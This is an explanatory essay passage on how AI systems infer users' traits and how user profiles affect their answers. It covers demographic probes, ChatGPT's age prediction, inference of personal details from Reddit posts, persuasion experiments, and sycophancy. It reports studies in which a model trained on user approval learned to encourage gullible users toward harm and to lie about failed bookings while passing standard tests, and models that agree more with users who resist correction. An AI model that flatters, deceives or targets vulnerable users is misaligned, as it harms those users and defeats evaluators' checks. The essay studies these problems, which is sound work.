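*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) disputes the conclusion that Chen and colleagues drew from their probes' accuracy. It reports on a classifier trained on the same conversations, using only the frequencies of words, word pairs and short strings of letters, without a language model. The table compares this classifier with the probes.

| Attribute | Best probe | Wording alone |
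|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Gender | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Education | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.97 | 0.96 |

The conversations made the task easy because they were written under instructions to reflect the user's gender, age or class. If an invented man asks about trimming his beard, the word "beard" is enough to identify him as a man. The probes would therefore score well whether or not Llama combines such clues into a judgement about the user. *How High Is 0.6?* leaves open whether Llama has a user model, and concludes that testing for one would require conversations in which the wording doesn't give the attribute away. The Hawaii experiment is better evidence than the accuracy figures, because a word count can't explain why the answer to the same question changed.

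Newer models have also done poorly when the conversations contained fewer obvious clues. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) tested whether Kimi K2.6, a frontier model from 2026, could guess users' characteristics from their conversations. It scored 58.6% for gender, compared with 49.8% for always guessing the most common group, but for age it scored 50.5% against 52.8%. The only other characteristic for which it beat this simple strategy was proficiency in English. Linear probes on Gemma and Llama models found some information about users' characteristics in the later layers, but their average F1 scores generally stayed below 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Either most chats contain little information about these characteristics or the models don't pick it up.

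A model's answer also may not reflect its guess about the user. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025), which studies how stereotypes affect such hidden personalisation, trained similar probes on newer open models and gave them a "no information" option. It also compared the models' answers with users' real attributes. When the user was a child, OLMo and Llama both miscalculated the birth year, so their answers implied a teenager. A researcher who looked only at the answers could mistake this arithmetic error for a wrong guess about the user's age.

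### How 19 people reacted to the guesses

Chen and colleagues built their probes into TalkTuner, a chatbot with a dashboard that shows the current guess for each attribute, with a confidence percentage. Users can also set an attribute themselves, for example by choosing "male" for gender, and have the chatbot rewrite its answer. Nineteen people used TalkTuner to get advice on a party outfit, a holiday and an exercise plan.

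After six turns, the guesses about age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average. A dashboard that always displayed "adult" and "college" and picked a gender at random would have been right about 83% of the time, because all 19 participants had degrees and, going by the published age bands, all or nearly all were adults under 65. Chen and colleagues didn't ask participants about their socioeconomic status, so nobody knows how accurate the guesses about it were with real people.

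Averaged over all turns, the guesses were right 70.4% of the time for men and 58.6% for women. The dashboard classified one woman as a man with little schooling after she asked for camping ideas, and did the same to a woman who mentioned that she didn't own any dresses. With so few participants, the gap could be due to chance, but the individual mistakes follow familiar stereotypes.

Stereotypes can produce guesses that are usually right but wrong for a whole group. Suppose that 60% of the people who ask for camping ideas are men. A system that guesses "man" every time will be right 60% of the time, which is better than chance, but it will be wrong about every woman. A developer might find that accuracy acceptable, even though the women would get worse advice whenever they asked for camping ideas.

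Eight participants were surprised that the guesses existed or were so accurate, seven worried about privacy, and five found it uncomfortable to see inferences about themselves. On average, participants still strongly wanted to see the dashboard in future (6.11 out of 7) and to use its controls (6.00). One said that if the user model was always there, she would "rather see it and be able to adjust it". Another pointed out that correcting the model can also be unpleasant, because a poor user would have to tell the system that they are poor.

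Nearly half of the participants used the controls to uncover biased answers. One asked for a ten-day trip to the Maldives, and when he set his socioeconomic status to low, the chatbot shortened it to eight days. Three got more detailed answers when they set their gender to male. A fourth, a woman, also got better answers that way and said it made her sad that "the settings to get a better answer didn't actually match my profile."

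The dashboard was sometimes most useful when the system had guessed wrong about the user. One man who hadn't mentioned his gender kept getting suggestions for dresses, and the dashboard showed that the system had classified him as female. Chen and colleagues saw several cases in which a mistaken guess matched the chatbot's behaviour. These are only anecdotes, but they suggest that the probes were detecting something that affected the answers even when nobody had altered the activations. The man's case also shows that users don't always want a neutral answer, since he would have welcomed a stereotypical one based on his actual gender.

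### What online posts give away

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) tested how much language models could infer about people from their posts on Reddit, where most people write under a pseudonym. In one example, someone complains about waiting at a junction for a "hook turn". GPT-4 inferred that the writer lived in Melbourne, where hook turns are common.

The test used 5,814 comments that 520 people wrote between 2012 and early 2016. Staab and colleagues read the comments and recorded what they could infer about eight attributes, including age, sex, location and income. They could see which forum each comment came from and could use a search engine for the hardest cases. GPT-4 could do neither, but its first guess matched their answer 85.5% of the time, and one of its first three guesses matched 95.2% of the time. Its first guess matched 97.8% of the time for sex, 86.2%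 for location and 78.3% for age, but only 62.5% for income, which had 40 cases.

GPT-4 was also about 100 times cheaper and 240 times faster than people. The labelling took them roughly 112 hours, so GPT-4 would need about half an hour. Profiling thousands of strangers used to require a team of investigators, and the cost protected most people. Half of the US population can be identified from little more than their location, gender and date of birth, so a few correct inferences may be enough to identify the person behind a pseudonym.

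However, nobody asked the commenters whether the labels were correct, so the 85.5% measures how often GPT-4 agreed with human investigators, who could have relied on the same stereotypes. It also covers only what the investigators felt fairly sure about. The test used 1,066 labels, about a quarter of the 4,160 needed to cover eight attributes for 520 people. Staab and colleagues also chose forums where people were likely to reveal personal details, so an average Reddit user probably gives away less.

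Removing obvious details from comments only partly prevents these guesses. Staab and colleagues ran the comments through a commercial tool that deletes places, names, dates and similar information. GPT-4's accuracy for location fell from about 86% to 55%, but no lower, because the tool left behind local slang and other indirect clues. In a simulation with 20 invented users, Staab and colleagues also had a chatbot steer friendly conversations towards revealing the user's age, sex and location. It got 59.2% of these right, although the simulated users had instructions not to disclose them.

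Later models can look people up online. *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics* (2025) found that three such systems guessed gender as accurately for suspended accounts as for active ones, which suggests that they relied mainly on the person's name even when they had access to more information. The GPT-based systems were less accurate about women's age and socioeconomic status than about men's, and one system based on Llama 3 8B classified no accounts as female.

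### How ChatGPT estimates who is under 18

OpenAI now uses age estimates to decide what a person may do with ChatGPT. Fortune (2025) reported in October 2025 that the company was building a system to predict whether a user was under 18. US regulators had already opened an inquiry into how chatbots treat minors. The system started operating in January 2026. Since August, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the company has automatically placed anyone it estimates to be a minor in a teen version with study tools, break reminders and stricter content limits.

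OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists the signals ChatGPT uses to predict a user's age: how long the account has existed, what times of day the person is active, how their use changes over time and what age they gave. OpenAI's current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics that people talk about. The prediction can change, so ChatGPT can move someone to the teen version after they have used the adult version for months.

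An adult in this position keeps their account but loses access to some content, such as romantic roleplay and graphic violence. They receive an email and can prove their age through Persona, an outside company, with a live selfie, an identity document or, in Italy, possibly both. OpenAI says Persona deletes the images within seven days and shares only a date of birth or an estimated age with OpenAI. If the check succeeds, OpenAI removes the restrictions and stops predicting the person's age.

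Neither of OpenAI's explanations of the system gives an error rate, but Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* relays a Wall Street Journal report that the system at one point mistook minors for adults about 12% of the time. At that rate, it would misclassify some 12 million of the roughly 100 million teenagers who use ChatGPT each week. OpenAI replied that its system performed to industry standards and that no such system is foolproof. How often it mistakes adults for minors is unknown, although TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports complaints from adults stuck in teen mode.

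### Why a good average can still mean many wrong guesses

The missing figure matters because ChatGPT has far more adult users than teenage ones. It has over a billion users a week, so 100 million teenagers would make up about a tenth of them. If 100 out of 1,000 users are minors and the system still misses 12% of minors, it will restrict 88 of them. The number of adults it restricts depends on its error rate for adults, and the table uses three invented values for that rate.

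| Share of adults mistaken for minors | Minors restricted | Adults restricted | Chance that a restricted user is a minor | Correct for all users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 88 | 18 | 83% | 97% |
| 5% | 88 | 45 | 66% | 94% |
| 10% | 88 | 90 | 49% | 90% |

In the last row, the system classifies 90% of all users correctly, yet more than half of the people it restricts are adults. Even a system that wrongly restricted only 5% of adults would restrict about 45 million out of 900 million.

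These mistakes would also be spread unevenly. A teacher who prepares lessons in the late afternoon talks about the same subjects as her pupils, at the same time of day. A system that restricts 5% of adults overall might restrict half of such teachers and hardly any accountants. Because the prediction can change, the same teacher could be treated as an adult one month and restricted the next.

### The case for age prediction and the case against it

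A system that relies on a stated date of birth protects only the children who answer honestly. In a 2026 survey cited in the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, 40% of 9- to 17-year-olds mentioned using ChatGPT. Mistaking a child for an adult is more harmful than the reverse. An adult in teen mode loses some content until they prove their age, whereas a child in the adult version might see depictions of self-harm or advice on extreme dieting. If leaving a minor unprotected is nine times as bad as restricting an adult, then under Horvitz's rule the system should restrict anyone who is more than 10% likely to be a minor. OpenAI's policy of choosing the safer version when it is unsure follows the same reasoning, and it will predictably restrict some adults by mistake.

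This argument holds only if the system identifies children and the teen version protects them. The Youth AI Safety Institute registered test accounts as adults and used them over many days. None switched to teen mode, even after testers said they were 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it. The testers may have behaved like adults in other ways, and real teenagers' accounts would have a longer history, so this doesn't show that the system never works. But it missed users who stated their age, and those are the easiest cases to detect. The teen version also failed to refer users to crisis help in more than a quarter of the cases where the testers thought it should have.

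The privacy objection is that finding minors requires profiling everybody. Adults who never see a restriction still have their topics and hours of use analysed. They can stop this by verifying their age, if their account has that option, or they can email an objection. Verification would require someone who has used ChatGPT under a pseudonym to show their face or an identity document to another company, and it could give OpenAI their date of birth, one of the details that make people easiest to identify. The check isn't a complete safeguard for children either. A commentator quoted in Malwarebytes' *ChatGPT for Teens tackles risky chats and homework shortcuts* points out that a teenager who passes as an adult leaves teen mode entirely.

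Some of these drawbacks would be easier to accept if people could inspect the guess. ChatGPT's settings show whether it treats an account as belonging to a minor or an adult, but OpenAI's description of that page mentions no confidence score or list of the signals used. The teacher could see that she had been classified as a teenager without learning that her lesson plans were the reason.

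## When a profile of the user makes an assistant agree too much

A guess about a user can be correct and still make the assistant's answers worse. Suppose an assistant's notes on Ben include "believes antibiotics cured his last cold", and he asks whether to get some for his current cold. The right answer is no, because viruses cause colds and antibiotics only work against bacteria.

The assistant can use the note to explain the answer better, by telling Ben that his last cold probably cleared up by itself while he was taking the pills. It can also use the note to please him, by telling him that antibiotics are worth a try since they worked last time. The second reply is sycophantic, even though it depends on the same correct inference as the first.

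### Why training on approval can reward the wrong reply

Suppose a company trains its assistant to get as many thumbs-up ratings as possible, and a tenth of the users who ask about antibiotics share Ben's belief. These users give the correct answer a thumbs-up 50% of the time and the wrong answer 80% of the time. The rest give the correct answer a thumbs-up 80% of the time and the wrong answer 20% of the time.

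| What the assistant does | Average approval |
|---|---|
| Gives everyone the wrong answer | 26% |
| Gives everyone the correct answer | 77% |
| Also uses the note to explain it, raising believers' approval to 60% | 78% |
| Gives the wrong answer only to believers | 80% |

Without a user model, the assistant can't tell the two groups apart, and it gets more approval by being honest with everyone. A user model lets it get the most approval by misleading the believers. Giving them the better explanation would earn more approval only if it raised the believers' approval above 80%.

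These figures are invented, and the evidence on what people really approve of is mixed. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) examined three collections of human choices between AI answers. On Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare models, people preferred the more agreeable answer 28% of the time and the less agreeable one 20% of the time. In the rest, the two were equally agreeable. In Community Alignment, which sampled people in five countries to study diverse values, the figures were 16% and 14%. Much of this agreement was justified because the user was right. But when users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, the more agreeable answer's lead on Chatbot Arena grew to 23 points, while people in Community Alignment preferred the less agreeable answer slightly more often. Quick votes by ordinary users therefore seem to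 reward sycophancy in some of the cases where it does harm. Like clicks, these votes may not match what people would want on reflection.

Companies also use language models to judge answers during training, and these judges can have the same bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write marking criteria for values such as "social harmony", for which it rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They trained a small Llama model on criteria for 20 values, and it agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% when the criteria favoured the opposite of each value. The effect is modest, especially since they had picked values likely to produce it.

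### Two weeks of real conversations

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) tests whether information about a user makes a model more sycophantic. The study collected interaction histories from 38 students at 11 US colleges. For about two weeks, the students asked a chatbot based on GPT 4.1 Mini whatever they would normally ask an AI system. Each student had one continuous conversation, averaging 90 messages, and could remove anything they didn't want to share.

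The researchers then gave five models ten personal dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was in the wrong. Readers had blamed the person asking in all ten. In one, a traveller takes a free hotel room while a friend without a visa spends 17 hours in the airport. Each dilemma ended with a question such as "Was I wrong?", and GPT-4o labelled a reply sycophantic if nothing in it suggested that the user had done anything wrong. Its labels matched the majority view of three human judges 81.5% of the time.

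Each model answered under three conditions: without history, with a student's full conversation, and with a memory profile of up to 20 sentences that a language model wrote from that conversation. The table shows the share of sycophantic replies without history, then the estimated change in percentage points.

| Model | No history | With conversation | With profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
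| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | no significant change |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |

For three of the five models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the conversation it summarized. But the profile came with an instruction to base the reply on the user's personality and the conversation did not, and Jain and colleagues acknowledge that the instruction may matter more than the information. In the two models for which they could check, agreement didn't rise significantly more when the model understood a student's personality better. Some of the increase also had nothing to do with the user, since filling the context with unrelated, machine-written conversations raised sycophancy by 5 points in GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 in Gemini and 15 in Llama. The Llama results are the least reliable,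 because the researchers had to exclude the 38% of students' conversations that made that model produce nonsense.

The rates without history are hard to interpret because Reddit's readers judged the original posts, while the models saw shortened versions that left out many details. In one shortened version, the user asks a friend whose hair keeps ending up in the food to wear a hairnet, and many people would find that acceptable. Changes from these rates are more informative, since the dilemmas stayed the same and a student's personality shouldn't determine whether the person in the story was wrong.

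The study also tested whether models mirror a user's politics. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini each explained a policy the US government could adopt on topics such as immigration and taxes, once with a student's conversation and once without. The students rated how closely each explanation matched their own views, on a four-point scale. On average, having the conversation made no significant difference to the ratings, but it did when the model could infer the student's politics from it. Explanations from a model with a very accurate idea of the student's views scored higher than those from a model that inferred nothing, by about 0.4 points for Claude and 0.24 for GPT 4.1 Mini. Political mirroring therefore depends on a correct user model, whereas flattery about personal conflicts apparently doesn't.

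### When the profile fits the question

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested the effect of a correct profile more directly. They wrote 3,298 messages to suit 953 invented people, and each message contained a claim that called for correction or doubt. They measured how often 14 models wrongly agreed, and how adding other text before the message changed that rate.

| Text before the message | Change in percentage points |
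|---|---|
| The person's profile | +7.0 |
| The profile, then that person's long conversation | +3.5 |
| The profile, then a long conversation about science and coding | +2.4 |
| Only a long conversation containing personal material | +1.7 to +2.6 |
| Somebody else's profile | almost none |
| Only the conversation about science and coding | −1.5 |

Here the profile increased agreement only when it was the right one for the user. This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that understanding a student's personality made no difference, because the students' profiles were unrelated to the dilemmas, while these messages suited the person in the profile. If a user makes a doubtful claim about herbal medicine and her profile describes a committed herbalist, the profile is evidence that she won't welcome a correction. A profile can therefore increase agreement in two ways, by prompting the model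 to be personal in general and by indicating what this user wants to hear.

The profile raised inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, but by only 0.3 points in Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. How the user wrote mattered more than the profile. Without a profile, the models agreed inappropriately 34% of the time with users who seemed closed to disagreement and 14% of the time with those who seemed open to it.

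### Models that learned which users to mislead

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed that training can produce a much more harmful version of this. They trained Llama 3 8B, which was already reluctant to give harmful advice, on approval from simulated users. In one setting, the users talked to it as they would to a therapist about problems such as smoking, gambling or theft. Each user had a written background that included their age, occupation, history and some character traits.

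A second language model played the chatbot's users and rated each reply from 1 to 10. Most users had traits suggesting independence and approved of sound advice. A minority seemed gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and approved when it encouraged what they were tempted to do. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the chatbot towards the highest-rated sixteenth and away from the lowest-rated sixteenth.

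The chatbot learned to encourage the susceptible users while still giving everyone else appropriate advice, even when only 2% of users were susceptible. In one conversation from this setting, a trained model praised a pharmacist's plan to take medication from work and sell it for gambling money. This is a more extreme version of the last row of the antibiotics table, because the policy that gets the most approval is to be honest with 98% of users and harmful to the rest. Removing the explicit statements that some users were gullible didn't prevent this targeting, because the chatbot used other cues.

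Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity did not detect the problem. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored the same as the original, probably because the test questions contained no sign of a susceptible user. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up 75% of the data. Using GPT-4o-mini to filter out harmful conversations before training worked better in some settings. In another setting, where the chatbot had learned to lie about failed bookings, the filter stopped the lies, but the chatbot began talking users out of booking instead.

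The experiment shows what a model can learn if some users reward harmful replies, but not how many real users do. The researchers told the simulated users to approve of bad advice, and the users' backgrounds made them easier to identify than real people would be. Fourteen released models show a milder form of the same selectivity by agreeing more with users who seem closed to disagreement, but this doesn't show that training on approval caused it.

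### Whether personal data makes AI more persuasive

A system with information about someone's beliefs might also be better at changing them. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 people had short online debates with GPT-4 or another person. Some opponents were given the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. GPT-4 with this information had 81% higher odds of moving participants towards its side than a human opponent without it.

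That comparison combines the effect of the personal data with the effect of using GPT-4. The advantage over GPT-4 without the data was 49%, but the margin of error runs from −3% to +128%. The original paper called this difference significant because of a calculation error, which the *Author Correction* (2026) fixed. The study therefore doesn't show whether the data helped.

A much larger study suggests that personal data makes models only slightly more persuasive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 people in the UK talk to one of 19 models about political issues. A model told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by about 8 points on a 100-point scale. Giving models the person's initial opinion and their reasons for it, or training them on such data along with demographic details, added 0.43 points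 on average and never more than 1. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence added 2.3 points. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate, so the greater danger in this study was plausible misinformation that would work on almost anyone.

Other results conflict. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, an early set of experiments with ChatGPT, found that messages matched to people's psychological profiles influenced their attitudes and intentions. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) suggests that studies may disagree because they use personal data in different ways, from a few demographic facts to a person's existing opinions. Accuracy matters too. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) found that charity appeals tailored to the wrong sort of person did worse than generic ones, so a system that often guesses wrong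 could lose what it gains from guessing right.

None of these experiments gave the model months of interaction history. A field experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, came closer to everyday use of an assistant. The researchers recruited 3,160 US voters to use a custom chatbot, and asked those who already used AI to bring a summary of their preferences from their old assistant. After four weeks, some of the chatbots began arguing against their users' views of universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally.

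Eight weeks with the persuasive chatbot moved opinions on basic income by 0.034 standard deviations, barely distinguishable from zero. A single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued the case moved them by 0.36. The main obstacle was that the persuasive chatbot had too few chances to raise the subject, since 40% of the people who used it never had a conversation in which it mentioned basic income. Velez and colleagues didn't compare the chatbot with and without the imported preferences, so the result doesn't show whether a user model would make it more persuasive once the subject came up.

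That obstacle does not apply to sycophancy, because Ben raises the subject of antibiotics himself and the assistant only has to confirm what he already thinks. Experiments that measure how far AI can move people away from their views would not detect this, because his opinion does not change.

### Remedies

The most detailed test of remedies, in *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026), concerns what a memory system saves. Simulated users expressed a misconception in one conversation, and the model later answered a question on the same subject. Among questions the model answered correctly without any history, the researchers measured how often it made the user's mistake when given the history. On moral questions, GPT-5.2's rate was 5.7% with the whole earlier conversation and 41.2% with notes from the memory add-on Mem0, although the notes averaged only 47 tokens.

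The notes had this effect largely because they kept the user's claim and left out the assistant's correction. Mem0's rate was almost the same whether the assistant had supported the misconception (43.7%) or challenged it (42.1%). The rate fell to 6.9% when the user admitted the mistake, so people can protect themselves to some extent by telling the assistant when they change their minds. The rate also depends on how the system presents a memory. In a separate comparison, labelling the original conversation as stored memories, instead of giving it to the model with minimal instructions, raised the rate on moral questions from 12.6% to 21.4%.

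Bensal and colleagues tried three changes to Mem0. They also checked that the system could still recall facts from long conversations.

| Version | Sycophancy, moral questions | Sycophancy, science questions | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 unchanged | 41.0% | 4.3% | 73.6% |
| Warning that memories may be mistaken | 26.5% | 2.4% | 72.6% |
| Notes also draw on the assistant's replies | 20.3% | 2.2% | 75.2% |
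| Summary of both sides instead of notes | 12.8% | 1.3% | 75.7% |

The summary worked best and didn't reduce recall, which shows that a memory system can be useful without making the model this sycophantic. The summary isn't ready for everyday use because it has no way to reconcile new information with old summaries. When the assistant's replies were included, the notes often attributed its correction to the user, as if Ben believed both that antibiotics cure colds and that they don't.

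A simpler idea is to withhold the profile when a question calls for a factual correction. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend this but didn't test it. Their results suggest that it could remove up to 7 points of inappropriate agreement on average, if the system always recognized when to withhold the profile. *PersistBench* (2026) defines the relevant questions as those whose answers should be neutral, factual and independent of the user's beliefs. This rule would help with questions about antibiotics, but science questions were the smaller part of the problem in the Mem0 test. The large increases came on moral questions, where it's harder to say whether someone's values are relevant.

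Withholding the profile also removes information that can help the assistant. When the simulated users had been right, the model used Mem0's notes to correct its answers to 87% of the moral questions and 38% of the science questions it had at first got wrong. Without Ben's profile, the assistant would lose the note that lets it explain why his last cold went away, and perhaps another about a penicillin allergy.

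An assistant could instead work out its answer without the profile and then use the profile only to explain it. Jain and colleagues propose a related check, in which a model compares its reply with the one it would give without any history. If the answer about antibiotics changes from no to yes after the model reads Ben's notes, and the notes give no medical reason for it, the change probably reflects what Ben wants to hear. Jain and colleagues haven't tested the check, and it can't catch a model that would have agreed with Ben even without the notes.
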